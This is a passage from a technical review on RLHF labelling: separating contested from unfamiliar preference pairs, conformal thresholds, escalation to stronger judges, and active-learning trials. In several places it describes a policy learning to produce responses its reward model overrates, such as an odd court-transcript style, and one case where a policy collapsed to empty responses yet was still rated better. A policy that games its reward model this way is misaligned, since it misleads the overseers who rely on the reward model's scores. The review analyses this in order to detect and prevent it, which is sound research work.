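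Without that correction, adding the two terms can also misrank items. An unfamiliar response with r(x) = 0.05 and a novelty term of 0.3 gets a total of 0.35, so a developer who labelled the highest totals first would reach the length pair before it. The sum is suitable for deciding when to withhold a verdict, but the developer needs to keep the two scores separate when choosing where to buy labels.

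Xia and Bouganis's method, SIRC, multiplies the classifier's doubt (1 minus its top probability) by a factor that is close to 1 for familiar inputs and grows as inputs become less familiar. If the doubt is small enough, the product stays small even for very unfamiliar inputs. With the default settings, the factor is about 1,100 for a response whose familiarity score is 10 standard deviations below the average for familiar data. But if that response has a reward margin of 10 points, the doubt is only 0.000045 and the product is about 0.05, nearly the same as for an ordinary response with 95% confidence. Training pushes the policy toward large margins, so a sum is safer than a product here.

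In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use one threshold to test whether the input is familiar and, if it is, a second to test whether the prediction is likely to be right. Their two-score rules did better than single scores on image benchmarks. Part of this advantage is guaranteed by one of their measures, because it uses the best pair of thresholds chosen after the fact and so can't do worse than either score alone. The gain was large when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but slight when they were similar. A fluent proof with a subtle gap is probably closer to the second case.

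Using a separate threshold for each score is slightly suboptimal, even if the scores are perfect. If each score has a limit of 0.3, an input that scores 0.25 on each will pass, even though its total of 0.5 would exceed a limit of 0.3 on the sum. This small loss seems worth accepting for escalation, because developers can use the threshold an input fails to decide what to do next.

### Estimating the density ratio

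The optimal rule needs g(x), which depends on how common x is among unfamiliar inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that familiar data alone is not enough to learn g(x). For any learning algorithm trained only on familiar examples, there are distributions of unfamiliar inputs on which its rule stays far from the best one, no matter how many examples it is trained on. In practice, they solve the problem by using an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, such as the logged inputs of a deployed system.

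In RLHF, the current policy's responses are roughly such a mixture, and collecting them takes no human votes. The developer can train a classifier to distinguish them from the responses that people have already compared. With equal numbers of each, a response that the classifier assigns to the current policy with probability 0.9 is w = 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as common there. Since the mixture contains a share π of unfamiliar responses, the odds that this one is unfamiliar are

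w/(1 − π) − 1

With π = 0.2, the odds are about 10 to 1. For a familiar response, w should be about 0.8, which gives odds of zero. The developer doesn't know π in advance but can estimate 1 − π from w on ordinary responses.

This works only approximately, because training also changes how often the policy writes familiar kinds of response. If the policy has merely started using more semicolons, the classifier may learn to treat semicolons as a sign of novelty. Checking which features the classifier relies on would catch the more obvious cases.

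### A separate filter for novelty

The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues compares the three rejector designs from the start of this discussion. A separated rejector, which filters inputs before the predictor sees them, suits novelty rejection because it only has to compare an input with the training data. It works with any predictor and makes the reason for a rejection easy to see. It also avoids running the predictor on rejected inputs, but in RLHF this saves little computation, and the developer needs the reward anyway to rank unfamiliar responses.

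A separated filter is poorly suited to detecting ambiguity because it would have to reproduce the predictor's behaviour without access to its output. A dependent rejector has that access, but it is only as good as its confidence measure. The reward margin is a bad measure for contested pairs, as the earlier AUROC values below 0.5 showed. The developer should instead use a model trained on several people's votes per pair and compare its predicted vote split with the reward model's ranking.

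An integrated model that has "reject" as one of its possible answers can learn to answer and to reject together. But changing the rejection rate may require retraining the whole model, and a single "reject" output doesn't show whether the input was ambiguous or novel. These drawbacks are serious when the policy, the reward model and the label budget change every round.

If the reason for a rejection doesn't matter, a system can reject any output that at least one of its rejectors rejects. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that when the rejectors overlap, identifying the reason takes more care, for example in choosing the order in which they run. The procedure above sends a response that is both unfamiliar and close to a 50% preference, like the transcript pair, to the unfamiliar group.

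Some outlier detectors never score an input higher than the most unusual training example, so a novelty threshold low enough to reject anything also rejects some training data. A developer can test whether a detector's scores keep rising outside the training data by scoring a few deliberately odd responses. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe local thresholds for cases where a score is more reliable in some regions than in others. A developer could set different thresholds for chat, code and mathematics, but would need more data to set each one.

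### Conformal prediction

A conformal predictor outputs a set of possible answers. When there are two possible answers, a set containing both signals ambiguity, and an empty set can signal novelty.

This separates the two basil pairs only if the measure of strangeness includes more than the margin. For example, strangeness could be the novelty score plus the probability that the model assigns to the other answer. Suppose that, whichever answer is chosen, 30% of past examples are at least as strange as the length pair and 1% are at least as strange as the transcript pair. The predictor keeps an answer if the share of past examples at least as strange is above ε, so with ε = 0.05, it keeps both answers for the length pair and neither for the transcript pair.

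The guarantee is that the set misses the true answer with probability ε, which is not the error rate on accepted verdicts. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues stress the difference and criticise earlier work for getting the second figure wrong. An empty set always misses the true answer, and a set with both answers never does. The remaining misses all occur in sets with one answer, so

error rate on accepted verdicts = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one answer

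With ε = 0.1, suppose 4% of sets are empty, 30% contain both answers and 66% contain one. The error rate on accepted verdicts is then 0.06/0.66, or 9%. If no sets are empty and 60% contain both answers, the error rate is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The error rate can rise further above ε as the share of contested pairs grows.

The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. Training a policy breaks this condition because its later responses differ systematically from its earlier ones. Suppose the accepted verdicts are wrong on 8% of familiar pairs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of accepted pairs are unfamiliar, the overall error rate is 9.6%. If training raises that share to 30%, the error rate rises to 17.6% at the same threshold.

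The developer can limit the problem by recalibrating in each round on a fresh random sample of the policy's responses. The sample can't consist of escalated pairs, since those aren't typical, and the developer shouldn't train the reward model on it before calibration. Labeling the sample also leaves fewer labels for the main task. A calibration set of 500 pairs would use up the whole budget in the example above.

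### Three systems and what their scores measure

Three recent systems set rejection thresholds with a statistical guarantee. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) and *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) decide when to accept a language model's verdict on a preference pair. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) decides when to accept an image as familiar.

| System | What triggers a rejection | What happens next | What the guarantee assumes |
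| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jung and colleagues | Simulated annotators disagree | A stronger model judges the pair, or the system abstains | New pairs come from the same source as the calibration pairs |
| Badshah and colleagues | The judge's average preference is close to 50% | The judge abstains | New pairs are exchangeable with the calibration pairs |
| Yamada and colleagues | The input looks unfamiliar | A person labels it | The distribution of unfamiliar inputs stays the same |

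Jung and colleagues prompt a model judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. If the average for the preferred response is too low, the pair goes to a more expensive model. If the last model is also unsure, the system abstains. "Escalate" in the paper's title therefore means sending a pair to another model rather than to a person. In one test on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the target was 85% agreement with people. The system judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people on 78% of pairs.

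The score seems to respond to ambiguity. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes per pair and found that the majority's average share was 81.5% on pairs where the system abstained and 90.2% on pairs it judged. With so few votes, the majority's share would average 69% to 75% even if everyone chose at random, so 81.5% is closer to an even split than it looks. The abstentions probably include many contested pairs and some that people found fairly easy, so a developer who sent them all to human judges to improve a reward model would spend part of the budget on the wrong pairs.

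When they also calibrated the system on responses from one set of chatbots and tested it on responses from others, it still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but none of those chatbots had been trained to maximize the judges' scores, whereas an RLHF policy learns to produce responses that its reward model overrates.

Badshah and colleagues query the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and compute the entropy of the average preference. If the judge gives response A 90% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60% and the entropy is 0.97 bits. The entropy rises both for close calls and for verdicts that depend on the order. It doesn't measure familiarity, so a court transcript would not be escalated if the judge confidently preferred it in both orders.

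The system's average error on three main benchmarks was between 9.7% and 9.9%, against a target of 10%. The share of verdicts it accepted depended heavily on the judge and the task. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, it accepted 25% of verdicts from the smallest judge and 54% from the largest. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions on reasoning, maths and code, it accepted only 2% from the smallest judge. The tests excluded ties, which removed some of the pairs where the score should matter most.

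A guarantee of this kind leads a system to reject contested pairs. Even a judge that always picks the majority will disagree with one person's choice on 45% of pairs that split 55/45, so it can accept only a few of those pairs if its overall disagreement rate must stay below 10%. Rejecting them makes sense for a benchmark, where rejected pairs are left out, but it doesn't mean they should get more labels.

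The two guarantees also differ in strength. For a target of 10%, Badshah and colleagues accept a threshold if the number of errors in the calibration set is at most a tenth of the accepted verdicts, minus one, which allows 29 errors in 300 accepted verdicts. This keeps the error rate below 10% on average over many calibration sets. Jung and colleagues want a 90% probability that the threshold from a particular calibration set meets the target, which would allow only about 22 errors in the same 300 verdicts.

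The third system comes closest to novelty-first escalation. Yamada and colleagues send a person every input that looks unfamiliar, and the person says whether it really is. People also label a random 20% of the other inputs. Each unfamiliar input found in that sample counts five times in the estimate of how many the novelty score misses. The system uses all these labels to retrain the novelty score and to keep the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts below 5%. At first, it sends people every input, until it has found enough unfamiliar ones to set a threshold.

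In tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, retraining the score let the system accept considerably more familiar images than adjusting the threshold alone. When the kind of unfamiliar image changed halfway through, the system wrongly accepted more than 5% of unfamiliar images for a while if the new kind was harder to detect. At first it exceeded 5% by more than a system with a fixed score did, because the retrained score had been fitted to the old kind. Using only recent labels sped up recovery but left less data for setting the threshold. The formal guarantee applies only when the distribution stays constant, and only to a more cautious version of the method than the one tested.

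RLHF developers could copy the random check on accepted responses, but they would need to check fewer than 20% of them. Suppose 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the filter accepts 5% of the responses to those inputs and 80% of the rest. People would then label the 35% of responses that the filter rejects, plus a fifth of the 65% it accepts, for a total of 48%. Checking 1% of accepted responses would require far fewer labels, but each miss found would count as 100 in the estimate instead of 5, making the estimate noisier.

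The person in this system also labels something different from what a judge in RLHF does. The person says whether an image belongs to a known category, while the judge says which response is better. A vote for the plain paragraph over the transcript doesn't show that transcripts are unfamiliar to the reward model. Once the reward model has learned from enough votes on transcripts, they become familiar, and the developer has to relabel them as familiar. Otherwise, a novelty score that keeps learning from the old labels would continue to flag them.

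## Testing whether the separation saves labels

The example with 500 labels assumed that every vote helps as much as the formulas predict. Several groups have tested such predictions by letting different scores pick the items to label and then measuring the improvement. If an epistemic score such as mutual information beats total entropy, separating the two kinds of uncertainty was useful. If it also beats random selection and other rules that take little computation, the score was worth computing.

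### Clear digits in a mostly ambiguous pool

Separation made a large difference when Mukhoti and colleagues tested it on Dirty-MNIST, the set of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits. Their pool had about 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Each run started with 20 labelled clear digits. In each round, the selection rule picked five more images to label, and the network was retrained on all the labelled images, up to a total of 300.

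With DDU's density score, the network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels, whereas with a single network's entropy it peaked at 50%. An ensemble of three networks allows a cleaner comparison because both scores come from the same networks, and there too mutual information did better than predictive entropy. SNGP and the density of a VGG-16 network did much worse, so not every novelty score brings this gain.

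The differences were smaller when the pool contained only clear digits. To reach 90% accuracy, the ensemble needed 155 labels with mutual information, 16% fewer than the 185 it needed with predictive entropy. A single network needed 160 with density and 245 with entropy.

The mixed pool was an extreme case: about 98% of its images were ambiguous, whereas well under half of the pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were divergent. The trial also had no random baseline. Random selection would probably have done badly, because it would have found only about five clear digits in 280 draws, but it would be a much stronger baseline in a pool with fewer ambiguous items.

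### Human preferences and redundant batches

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial on human preference data. The pool held about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had already voted on every pair, and the selection rule determined which votes to reveal, 320 at a time for 75 rounds. The reward model was an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. Its score was the average log-probability it gave to people's choices on held-out pairs, some from Reddit and some from news summaries.

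Plain mutual information did no better than random selection on the Reddit pairs. Gleave and Irving had reported the same result in 2022. Melo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Mutual information measures what one label would add if it were the only new one, so taking the 320 highest-scoring pairs can select many near-copies. Only about 70% of the prompts in the batches chosen this way were distinct.

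The loss from redundancy can be large. Suppose a batch has 320 transcript pairs, and people split in the same unknown proportion on all of them. Each pair scores 0.28 bits on its own, for a total of 89 bits, but the 320 votes together provide only about 3.6 bits.

The remedy was to add a second term to the score:

score = mutual information + β × (spread of the selected prompts)

The spread is an estimate of the entropy of the selected prompts in the language model's feature space. A prompt far from those already selected raises this estimate most, and the algorithm updates the term after every pick. The combined rule, BAL-PM, needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to perform equally well on Reddit pairs, and 68% fewer on news summaries. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the reduction on Reddit was still 31% to 33%. Removing either term made the results worse.

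Melo and colleagues also replaced mutual information with predictive entropy while keeping the spread term. The results were much worse, which they attributed to noisy labels, since annotators in such datasets typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that separation helps on real human preferences. But it is incomplete, because they averaged over all the held-out pairs, and that average doesn't show whether the saving came from skipping contested pairs or from something else.

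The setting also differs from RLHF in two ways. All the summaries existed before the trial began, so there was no drifting policy. The spread term depends only on prompts, so an answer to a common question about basil would not score higher for being written as a court transcript.

Mutual information failed more badly in Inoshita and Ueno's *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026). They trained a classifier on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion, and added 500 comments in each of 20 rounds. The final accuracy in three runs was 30%, 8% and 20% with mutual information, compared with about 46% with entropy and 45% with random selection. About a third of the training comments are labelled "neutral", so always answering "neutral" would probably have beaten all three runs.

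Inoshita and Ueno think the rule picked too many comments from rare classes and did nothing to keep its batches diverse. "Grief", for example, applies to only 77 of the 43,410 training comments. They leave testing more diverse batches to future work, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Another possible cause is the uncertainty estimate, which covered only the final layer of the network.

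Large batches aren't always a problem. In another trial, on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues selected 500 images per round by density and still clearly beat selection by a single network's entropy. But CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, whereas a policy's responses are more like GoEmotions, with a few common styles and many rare ones. Grouping similar responses and limiting the votes per group, as in the escalation procedure above, should prevent much of the redundancy. Keeping some labels for randomly chosen responses protects against the other danger, that the reward model learns mostly from unusual responses.

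### Counting votes instead

A much simpler rule did as well as mutual information in Lail's trial on ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. That many votes give a fairly accurate estimate of the true split of opinion.

A language model predicted the split on every item, and each item started with 0 to 10 human votes. Each selection rule then chose 10% of the items, 311 in all, to receive more votes. Lail measured how much closer the estimated splits moved to the votes of 50 other people. The error on an item is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The table shows the total reduction in error over the chosen items.

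| Selection rule | Error removed |
| --- | --- |
| Mutual information | 15.0 |
| Fewest votes first | 14.3 |
| Expected fall in squared error from one vote | 12.7 |
| Expected squared error | 12.1 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 8.2 |
| Model's stated confidence, lowest first | 8.1 |
| Entropy after adding the votes in hand | 6.9 |

Mutual information removed 83% more error than the entropy of the model's prediction, which did no better than random selection. But Lail had planned to test the third rule in the table, and that test was inconclusive because the rule's advantage over entropy was 4.5, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 9.4. The interval for mutual information's advantage, 1.7 to 11.9, excludes zero, but Lail compared several rules, and the best of several tends to look better than it is. The difference between mutual information and fewest-votes-first was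 only 0.7, with an interval from −6.3 to 7.1.

Lail's model explains the tie. It treats the language model's prediction as λ imaginary votes. With three possible answers, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta distribution.

Suppose the language model predicts 60% "implies", 30% "neither" and 10% "contradicts", and λ is 5. The prediction then counts as 3, 1.5 and 0.5 votes. If one person has voted "implies" and three "neither", the totals are 4, 4.5 and 0.5, and the new estimate is 44%, 50% and 6%. The expected fall in squared error from one more vote is

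G / (λ + n + 1)²

where n is the number of real votes and G is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. In this example G is 0.55 and λ + n + 1 is 10, so the next vote is worth 0.0055.

On ChaosNLI, the regression gave almost every item a λ close to 5, apparently because the language model was about equally familiar with all these short sentence pairs. The amount of evidence on an item therefore depended almost entirely on n. A vote is worth G/36 on an item with no votes and G/256, about a seventh as much, on an item with ten. G varies less, from 0.67 for an even three-way split to about 0.19 for a 90/5/5 split, so both rules mostly choose the items with the fewest votes.

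The tie would end if λ varied between items. Suppose two items have no votes and the same predicted split, but the prediction counts for 2 votes on one and 22 on the other. The simple rule ranks them equally, even though their values differ 59-fold, as calculated earlier. RLHF is closer to this case because almost every new response has no votes. To test the simple rule fairly, a developer would have to count the votes on similar responses. That count is itself a rough novelty score, and it may be good enough.

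Lail's simulations support this reasoning. They measure how far each rule falls short of the best possible selection. When λ varied most between items, random selection fell 85 percentage points short and entropy 81, while selecting by the estimated value of a label did almost as well as the best possible selection. Fewest-votes-first closed part of the gap and then levelled off. When all items had the same λ and the same number of votes, entropy did just as well as the epistemic score. When contested items also tended to be unfamiliar, the epistemic score still beat entropy by 50 points. The simulated items came from Lail's own model, so the results show how much there is to gain if that model is right.

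In another simulation, the model's assumptions did not hold. The advantage over entropy fell to only 3.6 points when the judge's stated confidence was meaningless and the quality of its predictions varied without any visible sign. Adding a moderately good measure of familiarity that did not come from the judge raised the advantage to 23.5 points. This favours computing the novelty score from features or density and ignoring the judge's stated confidence. In the earlier experiment with dice, the language model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description was nearly complete and the model's predictions were almost perfect.

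### Sending pairs to a stronger AI judge

Xu and colleagues tested whether their SNGP score serves the other purpose of escalation, which is to get a better verdict on the current pair. They sent pairs with a high u to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and used their own reward model, trained on 6,766 human comparisons, to judge the rest. The table compares this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

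| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy with SNGP | Accuracy with random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 92.3%. Sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 captured 86% of that possible gain when pairs were chosen by SNGP score and 36% when they were chosen at random. On RM-Bench, the reward model scored 68.0% and DeepSeek-R1 88.1%. Sending the largest share of pairs tested there captured 69% of the possible gain with SNGP scores and 45% with random choice.

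DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge the selected pairs, but selecting by score still saved time overall. On RewardBench, selecting by score reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

These results show that the score finds pairs the reward model gets wrong. They don't show that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped, because the only other routing rule tested, even in the appendix, was random choice. Xu and colleagues argue that a judge can add little on pairs with high aleatoric uncertainty, but they didn't try sending the judge the pairs with the smallest margins. Every pair in benchmarks like these has a right answer, so a small margin often just reflects the reward model's limitations, and sending those pairs might have worked well too.

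Part of the gain may come from recognising a question's subject. On RM-Bench's maths questions, DeepSeek-R1 was right 95.7% of the time and the reward model 59.5%. With the largest share of questions sent to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on maths rose to 83.5% with SNGP and 76.8% with random choice. On safety, where the two judges were nearly equal, SNGP added only 1.5 points. A rule that sent every maths and code question to DeepSeek-R1 would have been an informative comparison.

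Xu and colleagues also used the combined judge to train policies. The policy won 29.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard when they used the score to choose 18.3% of the pairs for DeepSeek-R1, 28.5% when they chose about as many at random, and 28.1% when the reward model judged every pair. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

DeepSeek-R1's verdicts were never added to the reward model's training data, so the trial can't show whether they would have made good training labels. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding the new labels to the data.

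### Choosing pairs to train a policy

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new responses for labelling during training. AI judges supplied all the labels. The policies were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

Random selection usually did as well as active selection or better. When GPT-5 judged answers to general instructions, a policy trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for one trained on actively selected pairs. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, a small Qwen model won 85.1% of the time when trained on random pairs and 66.4% when trained on selected ones. Active selection also lengthened each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy from 9 seconds to 181.

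This is a poor result for active selection, but the rule that Oh and colleagues tested doesn't measure a reward model's epistemic uncertainty. It first keeps the prompts on which the policy's own responses have the highest entropy. It then selects those prompts' pairs with the largest implicit reward margin, which compares how far training has raised the probability of each response.

The policy's entropy measures how varied its answers are. A request for a poem can have high entropy even if the reward model has learned from thousands of poems. If the policy answers every question about basil with nearly the same court transcript, its entropy is low and the rule tends to skip those prompts, even if nobody has judged a transcript before. The trial therefore doesn't test novelty-first escalation, but it does show that a random sample of a policy's latest responses is a strong baseline, perhaps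 because, as Oh and colleagues suggest, those responses are already informative.

One possible benefit of selection was that it sometimes prevented a policy from collapsing. On harmlessness, with a safety reward model as the judge, a Gemma policy lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks with random pairs and nothing with selected ones. But on general instructions, with a weak reward model as the judge, a Llama policy lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Neither result is reliable, because each average covers only three runs and some runs differed enormously.

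Automatic labels can miss a collapse. In one case, a Gemma policy's average response shrank from 206 characters to none, yet the safety reward model rated the policy better than the starting one more than 70% of the time. A few human votes on the empty responses would have exposed the error.

A different kind of rule worked better in Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models write responses, and an ensemble predicts every response's reward along with an upper and a lower limit. The rule picks two responses and a large language model says which is better. Melikidze and colleagues compared several rules, including these two:

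- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of possible preferences, which is close to pure epistemic selection.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper limit on the probability that one response beats the other.

Suppose the ensemble estimates a margin from −2 to 2 for one pair and from 2 to 4 for another. The predicted preference then ranges from 12% to 88% for the first pair and from 88% to 98% for the second. InfoMax would pick the first pair because its range is wider, and DeltaUCB would pick the second because 98% is higher than 88%.

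DeltaUCB and a similar randomised rule gave better policies and reward models than InfoMax and the other existing rules. The pipeline's datasets matched or beat those built with fixed rules while using as little as a sixth of the labelled data. This seems to contradict the theory, since a vote with a predictable result carries little information. Melikidze and colleagues draw on earlier work holding that a policy learns mainly from the difference in quality between two responses. A pair with an obvious winner can be a good example for the policy even if its label was easy to guess.

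This trial is of limited use to a developer buying human votes, because a language model can supply the obvious labels cheaply. All the labels in the trial came from a language model, so it provides no evidence about pairs that people disagree on. Like the ranking in the escalation procedure, DeltaUCB tends to favour the outputs that could do the most harm if the reward model overrates them, because its upper limit rises with both a response's predicted reward and the uncertainty of that reward.

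### Outputs the reward model cannot learn

Some labels on unfamiliar outputs are wasted because the model can't learn from them. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in models that answer questions about pictures. Active learning did no better than random selection. The selection rules kept choosing groups of questions that the models failed to learn, such as those that require outside knowledge or reading text in the picture. Active learning became more efficient when the pool contained fewer of these questions.

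Long proofs with a subtle gap could have the same effect in RLHF. A small reward model may be unable to follow a 300-line argument, however many human verdicts it trains on. A novelty score based on ensemble disagreement may then stay high, so the developer keeps buying votes on proofs. A score based on density falls once the training data contain enough proofs. The procedure then treats proofs as familiar and accepts the reward model's verdicts, although they are no better than before. This second failure is harder to notice because the novelty score falls as expected.

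To catch both, a developer can hold back from training some of the votes on each large group of similar responses. Suppose people have voted on 200 pairs of proofs, and the reward model trains on 150 of them. The developer collects a second vote on each of the other 50 pairs. If the two voters agree on 85% of them but the reward model's choices match theirs on only about half, people can judge the proofs and the reward model hasn't learned to. The developer then needs a stronger reward model, or has to keep sending proofs to people. If the two voters also agree only about half the time, the proofs are contested or too hard for these annotators, and the developer should ask a mathematician.

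Gibberish is a simpler case. Melo and colleagues warn that their spread term could favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered across the feature space. They compare this to the "noisy TV" problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of a screen showing random static. The screening step in the escalation procedure should mostly prevent wasting labels on gibberish.

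### A test to run

None of these trials both collected human votes on a drifting policy's outputs and reported results separately for contested and unfamiliar items. According to Lail, no public dataset has many votes per item and also includes items that vary in how familiar they are to the judge. A developer with a working RLHF system could build one.

1. Remove a few kinds of response, such as tables and dialogues, from the reward model's training data. The developer then knows which outputs are unfamiliar without relying on the novelty score under test.
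2. Build a test set with about 300 pairs for each combination of familiar or unfamiliar and clear or contested. Collect ten votes per pair, and never train on them.
3. Start every selection rule with the same reward model, the same pool of policy responses and the same budget, for example 500 votes in each of four rounds. Votes used to set thresholds or to train a predictor of splits count toward the budget.
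4. Compare novelty-first selection with mutual information, predictive entropy, small margins, random selection and fewest-labels-first. The last rule should count votes on similar responses, since new responses have none of their own.
5. Apply the same limit on votes per group of similar responses to every rule. Otherwise a rule could win only because its batches were more varied.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds, and write down the main comparison before seeing any results.

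Five of the ten votes on each pair should determine whether it counts as contested, and the other five should measure the reward model's error. If the same votes were used for both, a pair on which most people agree could draw several dissenters by chance, which would make the pair count as contested and also make an accurate prediction look wrong. Five votes sort the pairs only roughly. Counting three-to-two votes as contested would include 62% of pairs that divide people evenly, but also 8% of pairs that split 90/10. At $2 a vote, the whole test set would cost $24,000.

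On clear pairs, the developer can count how often the reward model picks the majority's choice. On contested pairs, the distance between the predicted and actual shares is more informative, because picking the majority side of a 55/45 split has little value. Three hundred pairs are just enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy between two reward models. If the models make different choices on 15% of the pairs, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.3 points.

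A second stage should train a separate policy with each reward model and have people compare the policies' responses. The first stage uses a fixed pool, so it can't show whether labelling an overrated style early keeps the policy from adopting it.

If separation saves labels, novelty-first selection should reduce the error on unfamiliar pairs faster than selection by entropy or small margins, and do almost as well on familiar contested pairs. If entropy selection clearly reduces the error on familiar contested pairs, votes on those pairs are useful. If fewest-labels-first does as well as novelty-first on every group of pairs, a developer can use vote counts instead of the more complicated novelty score. Pairs that are both unfamiliar and contested need a separate comparison, because the first few votes on them should help but later ones should not. The developer can find where the benefit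 stops by training separate reward models with one, three and ten votes per pair in that group.
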